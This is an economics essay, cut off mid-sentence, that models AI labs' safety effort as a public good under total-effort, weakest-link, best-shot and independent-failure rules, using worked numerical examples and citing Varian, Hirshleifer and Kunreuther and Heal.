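# Is AI Lab Safety Effort a Weakest-Link, Best-Shot or Total-Effort Public Good?

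## Safety as a public good among AI labs

In economics, a public good is something that many people can benefit from at once and that its provider cannot withhold from those who do not pay, such as national defence. AI safety, the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI systems, is partly a public good. A few companies known as labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems. When one lab prevents a disaster that would have spread beyond its own customers, its competitors and the rest of the world also benefit without paying.

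Scientists from China and the West, meeting in Venice in September 2024, declared it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explores the implications of that idea. The March 2025 paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, starts from a standard concern about public goods. Markets may supply too little safety because a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

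### The economic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry defines a public good as non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting. A lower chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic meets both conditions. An hour on a computing cluster is rival and excludable, because two labs cannot train on the same chips at the same moment and the owner can turn either of them away.

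Whether something is excludable depends on law and technology. A lab can make a new safety technique excludable for a while by keeping it secret or patenting it. Blomquist and colleagues add that the inputs to safety work, such as computing power, funding and specialist staff, are rival and excludable, like most things that companies buy. The lower risk that results from this work best fits the definition of a public good.

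An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. Pollution is the classic case. For AI, the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al.) gives the example of intimate images made of a person without consent. The victim bears the harm, which never appears among the costs of the company whose system produced the image. Safety effort creates positive externalities because it also protects people who did not pay for it.

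Free riding means spending less because others' efforts already protect you. A lab free rides if it hires no team to design tests for dangerous biological knowledge because it expects a competitor to publish such tests.

The encyclopedia entry illustrates the result with two people and a radio station, and the same numbers apply to two labs. Suppose a monitoring tool costs 150 to build and is worth 100 to each lab. If the labs split the cost, each gains 25. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each lab does better by not paying, whether its rival pays (100 instead of 25) or not (zero instead of a loss of 50), so neither builds the tool. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own choice.

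The social optimum is the set of efforts that maximises benefits minus costs for everyone affected. In this example, the optimum is to build the tool, because it costs 150 and the two labs together gain 200. Now suppose the tool would also prevent harm to the public worth 1,000. The net gain from building it rises from 50 to 1,050, but the labs' own payoffs do not change, so they still do not build it.

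Something like this may be happening in the current debate about speed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). But in October Anthropic published a prospectus for its initial public offering, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. If every lab reasons that way, full speed is an equilibrium even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

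### What labs spend, and what they get for it

Safety effort is the money, computing power, staff and time a lab uses to make a disaster less likely. It includes interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) and staff who read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It also includes the weeks a lab holds back a finished model for more tests, and the revenue it loses in those weeks.

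Outsiders cannot easily see how much labs spend on safety in total. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that an institute graded nine AI companies in July 2026 and found that the industry's weakest category was existential safety, the prevention of disasters that could affect all of humanity. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, it worked largely from public material, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Even if the low grades are fair, they do not show whether free riding is the cause. A lab might also spend little because it thinks the danger is small, or because nobody knows what to spend the money on.

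A lab has commercial reasons to make some safety effort even if it cares about nobody else. Good security keeps its trade secrets from competitors, and a model that doesn't leak customers' data or insult them helps it keep those customers. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic said this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm, all of which could damage its business.

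Competition can strengthen companies' own reasons to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. The product makers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest less than that, and less than would be best for the market as a whole, because it is not fully paid for the value its safety work creates. AI labs are mostly in the provider's position, so they may underinvest for the same reason.

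A single safety measure often benefits both the lab and the public. One example is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. If the weights were stolen, the lab would lose its lead over competitors, and the thief could use the model to harm people who have never dealt with the lab. A lab that considers only its own finances will spend on security until the next dollar saves it only a dollar, ignoring what that dollar saves everyone else. The theory therefore predicts that the lab will make some effort, but less than would be best for society. The gap should be small where the lab's own losses make up most of the harm and large where they make up little of it.

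Bengio and colleagues describe several features of the AI market that probably widen the gap. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. A lab that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. Lawsuits could in principle make companies pay for the harm they cause, but it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because a victim may be unable to tie the harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, application builder, deployer and user may all share responsibility. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet on how well these work over the long term. Bengio and colleagues write only that companies may lack sufficient incentives, and they do not estimate the shortfall.

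Racing can also undermine safety. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this line in support of joint safety research. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs that must devote more to safety offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

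### Who gets the protection

A lab's safety effort also benefits its rivals. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI (AI at the highest level of capability that any lab has reached) as a risk to its business, even if its own models are not the cause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the extreme case, in which a disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms. A smaller accident could instead help rivals, since the lab responsible may lose customers to them. Rivals therefore benefit most clearly from safety effort that prevents the worst outcomes.

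The public has the most at stake and makes no safety effort of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any further damage falls on other people. A lab that looks only at its own losses has no financial reason to prevent that damage.

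Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers what AI could cost shareholders but omits what it could cost everyone else. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, including details of who bore the costs. One entry concerns people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. The contrast illustrates the difference between private and external cost well, but it is weak evidence about motives, because a prospectus is meant to inform investors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit of the broader public. If its managers act on that duty, they take some of the public's stake into account and the gap narrows. On this point, Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort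 rather than results.

Many writers use the model in the economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Varian had in mind teams of programmers and system administrators who keep a computer system running, so he adds up only the benefits to the people who make the effort. For AI labs, that sum omits most of the people a disaster would hurt, so it sets the social optimum for safety too low.

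### Sum, minimum or maximum

The monitoring tool example assumed that contributions add up. Economists long assumed the same of public goods in general, until Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that other possibilities matter in practice. The aggregation rule is the function that turns separate efforts into one joint level of safety. Varian explains its three basic versions using the walls of a city.

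Under total effort, one wall defends the city, and the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. Under weakest link, the wall varies in height, and attackers come over at its lowest point. Under best shot, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

An example of three labs with efforts of 4, 2 and 1 shows how much the choice of rule matters. The first row below gives the joint level of safety under each rule, and each later row adds one unit of effort at a single lab.

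| Efforts of labs A, B and C | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 5, 2, 1 (A does more) | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 4, 3, 1 (B does more) | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 2 (C does more) | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The rule also changes each lab's incentives. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in a public good tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the total-effort rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. Varian notes that many real systems mix the rules. Some disasters fit none of the three exactly, such as those that any one lab could cause by itself.

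### A first attempt to match rules to risks

Blomquist and colleagues suggested a part of AI safety for each of the three rules. They assigned the joint development of standards for assessing safety to total effort, which they call aggregate efforts. They compared this to controlling chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Controlling them needed broad participation from both the countries that made the gases and those that used them. They assigned basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where someone develops or deploys AI to the weakest link, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger everyone, much as a disease can cross borders from wherever it first appears. They assigned research breakthroughs to best shot, such as methods of formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified). For these breakthroughs, they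 advised concentrating resources on a few key problems and then making sure the solutions can spread.

The assignments are plausible, but they take up only three short paragraphs, and the paper contains no formal model or test for telling which rule applies. Some assignments seem to fit more than one rule. In discussing total effort, for example, Blomquist and colleagues worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules, but this concern about the lowest standard fits more naturally under weakest link. A breakthrough in verification may need only one successful team, but it protects nobody until labs use it, and it is a separate question whether one careless lab can undo the benefit. The jurisdictions in their account are also countries, whereas a handful of companies make the decisions about testing, security and release.

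They raise two difficulties for any version of the idea. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it widely could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. And if companies expect to have to give away safety advances they paid for, they may invest less in them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that large upfront costs and benefits that go partly to others probably lead to too little exploratory safety research.

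Blomquist and colleagues conclude that solutions should match the nature of the problem, and the table shows what can happen when they don't. If a risk follows the weakest-link rule, a government that pays lab A to do more wastes its money, because joint safety stays at 1. If it follows the best-shot rule, a regulator that compels lab C to double its effort raises C's costs but leaves joint safety at 4. There is no reason to expect the theft of weights, misuse by customers, safety research and misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) all to follow the same rule. Each needs to be examined separately to determine whether joint safety depends on the sum of the labs' efforts, the lowest effort, the highest, or some rule in between.

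## Three ways efforts combine, and who pays under each

Varian built Hirshleifer's three rules into a small model in which each party weighs the cost of its own effort against its stake in the outcome. The model can be solved by hand to determine which lab pays for the effort, how likely a disaster remains, and how far the result falls short of the social optimum.

### The model

Write xᵢ for the effort of lab i and F for the joint level of safety, which is the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts. P(F) is the chance that no disaster happens. A higher F always raises this chance, but each further unit helps less than the one before. Lab i receives a benefit vᵢ if there is no disaster, and every unit of its effort costs it cᵢ whatever happens. Its expected payoff is therefore

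P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Each lab chooses xᵢ to make its own payoff as large as possible, taking the other labs' efforts as given. The social optimum maximises the sum of these payoffs:

P(F)(v₁ + v₂ + …) − (c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …).

Suppose P(F) = 1 − exp(−F), so that the chance of disaster is exp(−F). With no effort, disaster is certain, and each unit of F removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Lab A values safety at 20, lab B at 10 and lab C at 4, perhaps because A has more revenue to lose. A unit of effort costs each lab 1, which could stand for a billion dollars. These numbers are invented only to show how the rules differ.

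Most of the results follow from a single calculation. If lab i can raise F by its own effort, a small increase is worth vᵢ exp(−F) per unit to the lab and costs 1 per unit. The lab therefore continues until the chance of disaster, exp(−F), falls to 1/vᵢ, or to cᵢ/vᵢ if the unit cost is cᵢ. Acting alone, A would stop at a 5% chance of disaster, B at 10% and C at 25%. These levels require efforts of ln 20, ln 10 and ln 4, or about 3.0, 2.3 and 1.4.

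### Total effort: the lab with the most at stake pays

Suppose A supplies 3.0 units under total effort and brings the chance of disaster down to 5%. At that level, another unit of effort would return only half its cost to B (10 × 5% = 0.5) and only 0.2 of its cost to C, so both do best by contributing nothing. A wouldn't gain by supplying more or less, so no lab wants to change its choice.

No other Nash equilibrium exists. If the total were below 3.0, A would gain by adding to it. If the total were 3.0 and B supplied part of it, B would gain by cutting back. A therefore supplies all the effort and gets a net payoff of 16.0, while B gets 9.5 and C gets 3.8 for contributing nothing. Varian states more generally that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is, and everyone else free rides on that party's effort.

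The three labs together value safety at 34, so the optimum is 3.5 units of effort, which lowers the chance of disaster to 1/34, or 2.9%. The extra half unit costs 0.53 and is worth 0.70 to the three labs together but only 0.41 to A, so A doesn't supply it.

Because all three labs have the same costs, the optimum doesn't depend on which of them does the work. When costs differ, the lab with the lowest cost should do all of it, but Varian points out that the "wrong" party may do it instead. Suppose B finds a cheaper method that cuts its unit cost to 0.6. A still has the higher ratio of benefit to cost (20, against 16.7 for B), so A still pays and the chance of disaster stays at 5%. If B did the optimal amount of work, the chance would fall to 1.8% and B would spend 2.4, less than the 3.0 that A spends.

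The implausible result that one company pays for all of the industry's safety work depends on the assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. Suppose instead that each extra unit costs a lab more than the last, because it hires the most suitable people first, and that its total cost is, say, half the square of its effort. Then A supplies 1.5 units, B 0.8 and C 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 7.6%. At the optimum, each lab supplies 1.1 units and the chance is 3.3%. Labs can therefore free ride and still do some safety work. Under either assumption, A does the most and the three labs together do too little.

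The order in which labs act also matters, because they can often see what their rivals have already done. Varian works out what happens when two parties choose in turn. With only A and B, if A moves first and commits to spending nothing, B pays for 2.3 units. A's payoff is then 18 instead of 16, but the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 10%. If B moves first, it spends nothing and A pays for 3.0 units as before. Varian concludes that, under total effort, taking turns never makes the system more reliable and may make it less so, and that the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio should therefore go first.

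A's commitment to do nothing works only if A cannot change its mind. Once B has provided 2.3 units, A could add 0.7 more and bring the chance of disaster from 10% back to 5%, which is worth 1 to A. A would want to do this, and B would expect it and so would not have provided the 2.3 units in the first place. A lab can always hire more safety staff next year, so a commitment to do nothing is probably hard to make believable. A published budget or a signed contract for computing power might make it believable for a while.

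### Weakest link: the least willing lab sets the level

Under weakest link, a lab will match the lowest effort among the other labs, but only up to its own stopping point. Lab A would match them up to 3.0 units, Lab B up to 2.3 and Lab C up to 1.4.

This makes every common level of safety from 0 to 1.4 an equilibrium. If all three labs supply 1 unit, for example, none gains by doing more, because the minimum would stay at 1, and none gains by doing less, because each unit of safety is still worth more to it than it costs. All three labs prefer 1.4 to any other level in the range, and both Hirshleifer and Varian treat it as the natural outcome, although nothing in the model guarantees that labs choosing at the same time will reach it. Even at 1.4, the chance of disaster is 25%.

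A's strong interest in safety has no effect under weakest link. If A valued safety at 200 instead of 20, the chance of disaster would stay at 25%, because C still stops at 1.4. Under total effort, it would fall from 5% to 0.5%. The model is extreme in making A's extra effort worthless. Cornes and Hartley (2007) treat Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as the limits of two broader families of goods, called weaker-link and better-shot.

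Under weakest link, all labs make the same effort at the optimum, because anything above the minimum is waste. Raising the minimum by one unit costs 3, one for each lab, and the labs together still value safety at 34. Effort should therefore continue until the chance of disaster is 3/34, or 8.8%, which takes 2.4 units from each lab. That is three times the optimal risk under total effort. Varian shows that optimal risk is generally higher under weakest link, because every party must contribute to each improvement and safety therefore costs more to produce. A regulator who asked for the same level of safety under both rules would be asking for too little under total effort or too much under weakest link.

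Moving from the best equilibrium to the optimum is also not in everyone's interest.

| | Payoff at the best equilibrium (1.4 units each) | Payoff at the optimum (2.4 units each) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 13.6 | 15.8 |
| Lab B | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Lab C | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Total | 21.3 | 23.7 |

C loses 0.4 by the move. Hirshleifer made the same point with geometry in a 1985 correction to a faulty diagram in his original article. Both parties gain from more effort up to the point where the less willing one would stop. Between that point and the one where the more willing party would stop, one can gain only at the other's expense, and the efficient level lies somewhere in this range. In the example A gains 2.2, so it could pay C more than C loses and still gain. The payment would have to depend on C doing the extra work, because an unconditional gift would not change C's choice.

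### Best shot: the wrong lab may pay

Under best shot, at most one lab has a reason to contribute. The 2002 workshop version of Varian's paper treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with only the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio contributing. That is one equilibrium. If A supplies 3.0 units, B and C do best by supplying none, and the chance of disaster is 5%.

But suppose B supplies 2.3 units and the others supply nothing. B has no reason to change, because it is already at its own stopping point. C would have to supply more than 2.3 units to make any difference, and that would cost C far more than it is worth. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% is worth 1 to A, since 20 × (10% − 5%) = 1. Under total effort, A could do this by adding 0.7 units to B's work. Under best shot, B's work doesn't count toward the 3.0 units A needs, so A would have to supply them all itself. A therefore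 supplies nothing and gets a payoff of 18, two more than if it supplied the 3.0 units. No lab wants to change, so this is a second equilibrium, with twice the risk of the first.

C cannot end up as the only lab supplying safety effort. If C alone supplied 1.4 units, the chance of disaster would be 25%. Cutting it to 5% would be worth 4 to A and would cost A 3.0, so A would step in. A can free ride on another lab only if that lab values safety at more than about 5.

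The optimum is 2.9%, the same as under total effort. Labs with equal costs can share the work in any proportion under total effort, but under best shot one lab has to do it all, because 3.5 units split between two labs give less protection than 3.5 units at one lab. If costs differ, generally only the labs with the lowest cost should contribute, a result Varian attributes to Hirshleifer.

Both equilibria require the labs to know which of them will do the work. If they don't, they may all hold back, or two of them may do the same work. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"*, analyse identical players who cannot tell what the others will do. In their equilibrium each active player picks its effort at random, and adding active players tends to lower both individual efforts and the level of the public good.

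The effect of this uncertainty can be calculated for two labs that each value safety at 10. A lab's effort x matters only if its rival has done less. For a lab to be willing to choose at random between different levels of effort, a little extra effort must bring an equal expected benefit at each level, which requires 10 exp(−x) × (the chance that the rival does less than x) = 1. Each lab therefore has a 10% chance of doing nothing and otherwise supplies between 0 and 2.3 units. Its overall average is 1.4 units, so the two labs together supply 2.8 on average, and they face a 19% chance of disaster. If they could agree that one of them would do the work, that lab would supply 2.3 units and the chance of disaster would be 10%. Without an agreement, the chance rises to 24% with three such labs and 30% with ten.

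### When the rules change places

The example with labs A, B and C seems to contradict Hirshleifer's finding that the shortfall in effort tends to be smallest under weakest link and largest under best shot. The labs supply 57% of the optimal effort under weakest link and 85% under total effort. Under best shot, they supply 85% if A makes the effort and 65% if B does.

The contradiction disappears when the labs are alike. Suppose three labs each value safety at 10. Under total effort they stop at a 10% chance of disaster, although the optimum is 3.3%. Under best shot the optimum is also 3.3%, but the outcome is 10% if one lab reliably makes the effort and 24% if the labs cannot coordinate. Under weakest link they can reach 10%, which is the optimum in this case. Each lab supplies a third of the effort needed to raise the minimum and receives a third of the benefit, so the level that is best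 for each lab is also best for the group.

Hirshleifer's ranking therefore depends on how much the labs differ. Large differences in how much they value safety do little damage under total effort, where the lab that values it most sets the level, but a lot under weakest link, where the lab that values it least does. AI labs differ considerably in size, funding and apparent concern about catastrophe, so the favourable result for weakest link is a doubtful guide to their behaviour.

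Some experimental evidence supports the theory. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that when subjects moved one after another, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules. When they chose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, they made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal. Labs are probably between these two conditions, since they can see a rival's published research but not its security budget. The subjects also knew which rule applied, whereas no one can claim to know this for AI.

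### Adding the public

Now suppose a disaster would also harm people outside the labs, and that avoiding it is worth 966 to them. The total value of safety rises from 34 to 1,000. This changes the optimum but not the equilibria, because the labs' own payoffs stay the same.

Under total effort and best shot, the optimal chance of disaster falls from 1/34 to 1/1,000. Under weakest link, it falls from 3/34 to 3/1,000. The last column of the table gives the combined loss to labs and the public from stopping at the equilibrium rather than the optimum.

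| Rule and equilibrium | Who pays | Chance of disaster | Optimum for the labs alone | Optimum with the public | Loss against the optimum with the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A, 3.0 units | 5% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 45 |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | Each lab, 1.4 units | 25% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 234 |
| Best shot, A pays | A, 3.0 units | 5% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 45 |
| Best shot, B pays | B, 2.3 units | 10% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 94 |

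If only the labs are counted, free riding under total effort causes a combined loss of just 0.17, out of a possible 29.5. Including the public makes the loss more than 250 times as large, and most of that loss does not come from free riding among labs. Even if A, B and C merged into one company, it would still leave the risk at 2.9%, 29 times the optimal level. Cooperation among labs would solve only the smaller part of the problem, unless they also took the public's losses into account. Varian proposes charging parties for the losses they impose on others, through fines or liability.

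Under total effort, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% takes 3.9 more units. If A supplied them all, it would gain about 1.0 in extra safety, for a net loss of 2.9, while the public would gain 47. Under weakest link, each lab would have to go from 1.4 to 5.8 units, which for C is more than its whole stake in safety of 4. Appealing to C's own interests would therefore not bring it to the optimum, and without outside money C would do better to leave the industry, if leaving costs it nothing.

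The size of these gaps depends on the formula for P(F). With the exponential, every unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk, so reaching very low risks takes relatively little effort. If instead P(F) = F/(1 + F), progress slows down much sooner. The chance of disaster under total effort is then 22% in equilibrium and 3.2% at the optimum with the public, a factor of 7 compared with 50 under the exponential. Under weakest link the figures are 50% and 5.5%. Nobody knows which curve fits AI better, and different risks may well follow different curves. Risk is higher in equilibrium than at the optimum under both curves, but a claim that labs spend some particular fraction of the right amount would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

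### What happens when more labs join

Under total effort with identical labs, adding labs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but increases its shortfall from the optimum. Ten labs that each value safety at 10 stop adding effort once the chance of disaster falls to 10%, just as one lab would. The optimal chance of disaster falls as labs are added, because each new lab also benefits from safety. It is 10% for one lab, 3.3% for three and 1% for ten.

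When the labs differ, a newcomer changes the outcome only if its cost of effort is the lowest or highest in the group. Varian imagines drawing parties at random from a population in which everyone values the system equally but the cost of effort varies. Under total effort, the party with the lowest cost determines reliability. A larger group is likely to contain someone with a lower cost, so reliability increases as the group grows. Under weakest link, the party with the highest cost determines reliability, so reliability decreases as the group grows.

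The same thing happens when labs value safety differently. Suppose a fourth lab, D, joins A, B and C, and values safety at 2 in one case and at 40 in another.

| Chance of disaster | Without D | D values safety at 2 | D values safety at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Weakest link, best equilibrium | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Best shot | 5% or 10% | 5% or 10% | 2.5%, 5% or 10% |

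A careful newcomer, D, is certain to help only under total effort, where D does all the safety work and A stops contributing. Under best shot, D may do the work, but D may also free ride while A or B does it, so the risk could stay at 10% even though D is the most safety-minded lab in the industry. Under weakest link, a careful newcomer has no effect on the risk, while a careless one doubles it.

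These comparisons hold everything else fixed, which favors the newcomer. A new lab would also take customers from the others, which might reduce what they have to lose, and it would bring new models that could go wrong. Under the total-effort and best-shot formulas, a lab that makes no safety effort adds no danger, which is implausible for risks that start in a lab's own systems.

Varian's last and most reassuring result on the number of parties is that, when identical parties face a weakest-link problem, the best equilibrium is also the social optimum, however many parties there are. If n labs each value safety at v and pay c per unit, the group's benefit and cost from raising the minimum are both n times one lab's, so n cancels out. This result is also the easiest to misapply, because a quick reading could suggest that similar labs facing a weakest-link risk need help only with coordination.

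The cancellation works only if a disaster harms nobody outside the labs. If safety is worth W to the public, the optimal chance of disaster in the example becomes n/(nv + W), but the lowest chance the labs will reach on their own is still 1/v. For three labs that each value safety at 10, with a public stake of 970, the optimum is 0.3% and the best equilibrium is 10%. The risk would be 33 times the optimum even if the labs were identical and perfectly coordinated. Doubling the number of labs to six would raise the optimum to about 0.6%, because twice as many labs would have to make each improvement, but would leave the best equilibrium at 10%.

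## When any one lab can cause the disaster: rules between the pure cases

Writers on security often use "weakest link" for any situation in which a single failure harms everyone. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an article on contests between attackers and defenders, applies the term wherever a system stays intact only if its owner defends every point of attack. Under Hirshleifer's narrower rule, joint safety equals the lowest effort made by any lab. If each lab could cause a disaster by itself, and the labs' failures are unrelated, joint safety is instead the product of their separate chances of avoiding disaster, which is the rule of independent failures.

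Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give the example of Barings, a long-established British bank that collapsed because of one trader's positions in its Singapore branch. Each division of such a bank has some chance of ruining all the others, so a prudent division removes only the risk it creates itself.

Suppose lab A has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, lab B 2% and lab C 10%. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.873, so the chance of disaster is 12.7%. Under a weakest-link rule it would be 10%, which is C's risk alone.

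| Change | Joint risk, independent failures | Joint risk, weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 10% |
| C halves its risk to 5% | 7.8% | 5% |
| A halves its risk to 0.5% | 12.2% | 10% |
| A fourth lab joins, with a risk of 1% | 13.6% | 10% |

Improving C's safety matters most under both rules, which is probably why people confuse them. But when labs fail independently, extra care by A still helps, and a new lab adds risk however careful it is.

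A one-percentage-point cut in risk lowers joint risk by almost the same amount at any of the labs, because joint risk is close to the sum of the separate risks when those are small. Cutting C's risk by one point lowers joint risk by 0.97 points, and cutting A's by one point lowers it by 0.88. C matters more because its risk can fall by ten points, while A's can fall by only one.

### When failures share a cause

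The product formula assumes that labs fail independently. This may be wrong for AI labs, because a flaw in a shared training method could appear in all their models. Suppose three labs each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 14.3% if their failures are independent, but only 5% if a common cause makes either all three fail or none.

Weakest link is the right rule when failures coincide completely. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models this case. Each developer chooses how much freedom to give its technology, and the technology causes a catastrophe if that freedom exceeds an unknown threshold that is the same for everyone. Only the least restrained developer affects the risk, because if its technology is safe, everyone else's is too. Polborn compares this to the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that a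 nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size could do that, it would do so no matter who built it.

How labs' failures are connected can matter more for incentives than for total risk. With A, B and C at 1%, 2% and 10%, joint risk must lie between 10% and 13%, whatever the connection. But if one of the three labs at 5% halves its risk, joint risk falls from 14.3% to 12.0% when failures are unrelated and stays at 5% when they coincide. Most AI risks are probably somewhere in between, since labs share many methods but also make their own mistakes.

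### What each lab leaves out

Write pᵢ for the chance that lab i causes the disaster, and S for the chance that all the other labs avoid causing one. As before, lab i values safety at vᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ. Its expected payoff is

(1 − pᵢ) × S × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

If one more unit of effort lowers pᵢ by mᵢ, that unit is worth mᵢ × S × vᵢ to the lab. The lab therefore keeps adding effort until

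mᵢ × S × vᵢ = cᵢ.

The same unit also protects the other labs and the public. If V is the sum of all the labs' stakes and W is the public's stake, the social optimum requires

mᵢ × S × (V + W) = cᵢ.

These conditions differ only in the stake. A lab counts only the fraction vᵢ/(V + W) of the harm it could cause, which is one third when there are three identical labs and no harm to the public.

Suppose a lab that makes no safety effort has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and each unit of effort removes about 63% of the lab's remaining risk. Each lab values safety at 100 and pays 1 per unit of effort. Three such labs supply 3.0 units each, and joint risk is 3.0%. At the optimum, they would supply 4.1 units each, and joint risk would be 1.0%. The table compares these results with the weakest-link case.

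| Number of identical labs | Weakest link, best equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum | Independent failures, equilibrium | Independent failures, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 10.5% | 1.0% |

Varian's result that identical parties can reach the optimum by themselves therefore does not hold when failures are independent. It held under weakest link because the labs share the effort behind each improvement equally, as they do the benefit. Under independent failures, one of three labs can improve joint safety alone, but it does all the work and gets only a third of the benefit.

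Each of the three labs would be about 0.9 better off if they all stayed at 4.1 units. But each would gain even more by cutting back towards 3.0 while the others stayed at 4.1, so they would need some way to hold one another to an agreement. If a disaster would also cost the public 9,700, the optimal risk falls to 0.03%, but the labs still leave the risk at 3.0%.

Free riding is milder in one respect than under total effort, because a rival's safety work cannot replace a lab's own. A lab that does nothing keeps its 20% chance of causing a disaster no matter how careful its rivals are, so every lab in the example makes some effort.

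*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies this reasoning to the pace of research. In its model, a catastrophe at any of three labs destroys what all three have at stake, and each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The paper compares the resulting pace with the one that would be best for the labs jointly. This comparison leaves out harm to outsiders and the benefits customers get from AI, so it does not measure how far the pace is from the social optimum.

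### Interdependent security

Because of the factor S in these conditions, the more likely a lab's rivals are to cause a disaster, the less the lab gains by not causing one itself. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, put this effect at the centre of their theory of how firms protect themselves when their safety also depends on others.

Kunreuther and Heal's main example is an airline deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening catches bombs in the bags the airline checks in, but not in those that arrive from other airlines. They suppose that an airline without screening has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 10% chance of loading one that explodes on its only rival's plane. An explosion costs 1,000. If the rival screens its bags, screening is worth 200 to the airline. If the rival does not, screening is worth only 180, because there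 is a 10% chance that a bomb from the rival would destroy the plane anyway. If screening costs 185, the airline will screen only if it expects its rival to do so.

With ten airlines, screening is still worth 181 to an airline when none of the others screen. A bomb can explode only once, so the more airlines there are, the less likely a bomb from any one rival is to reach a given airline. A computer virus, by contrast, can damage every machine on a network. With the same probabilities, protecting a computer is worth 77 to its owner when it is connected to nine unprotected computers, and 9 when it is connected to 29. The incentive approaches zero as the network grows.

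An AI catastrophe resembles the virus more than the bomb, since it could harm every lab at once. But there are only a handful of frontier labs. If two rivals each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a third lab's safety effort is still worth 81% of what it would be worth if they were perfectly safe. A lab loses most of its incentive to invest in safety only if its rivals are so dangerous that disaster is likely whatever it does.

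At lower levels of risk, the larger problem is that a lab ignores the harm it does to others. The same is true of the airlines. When the rival already screens, an airline that starts screening saves itself 200 and its rival 100. Its screening would benefit the two together at any price below 300, but the airline will not pay more than 200.

Kunreuther and Heal treat protection as a yes-or-no choice that removes all of an agent's own risk. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, object that no security technology protects perfectly. In their version, users can choose any amount of effort, but no amount brings their expected losses to zero. They also find underinvestment, so that result does not depend on the yes-or-no choice.

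### From the lowest effort to the highest

Weakest link, total effort and best shot are all points on one scale. For n labs with efforts x₁ to xₙ, let joint safety be

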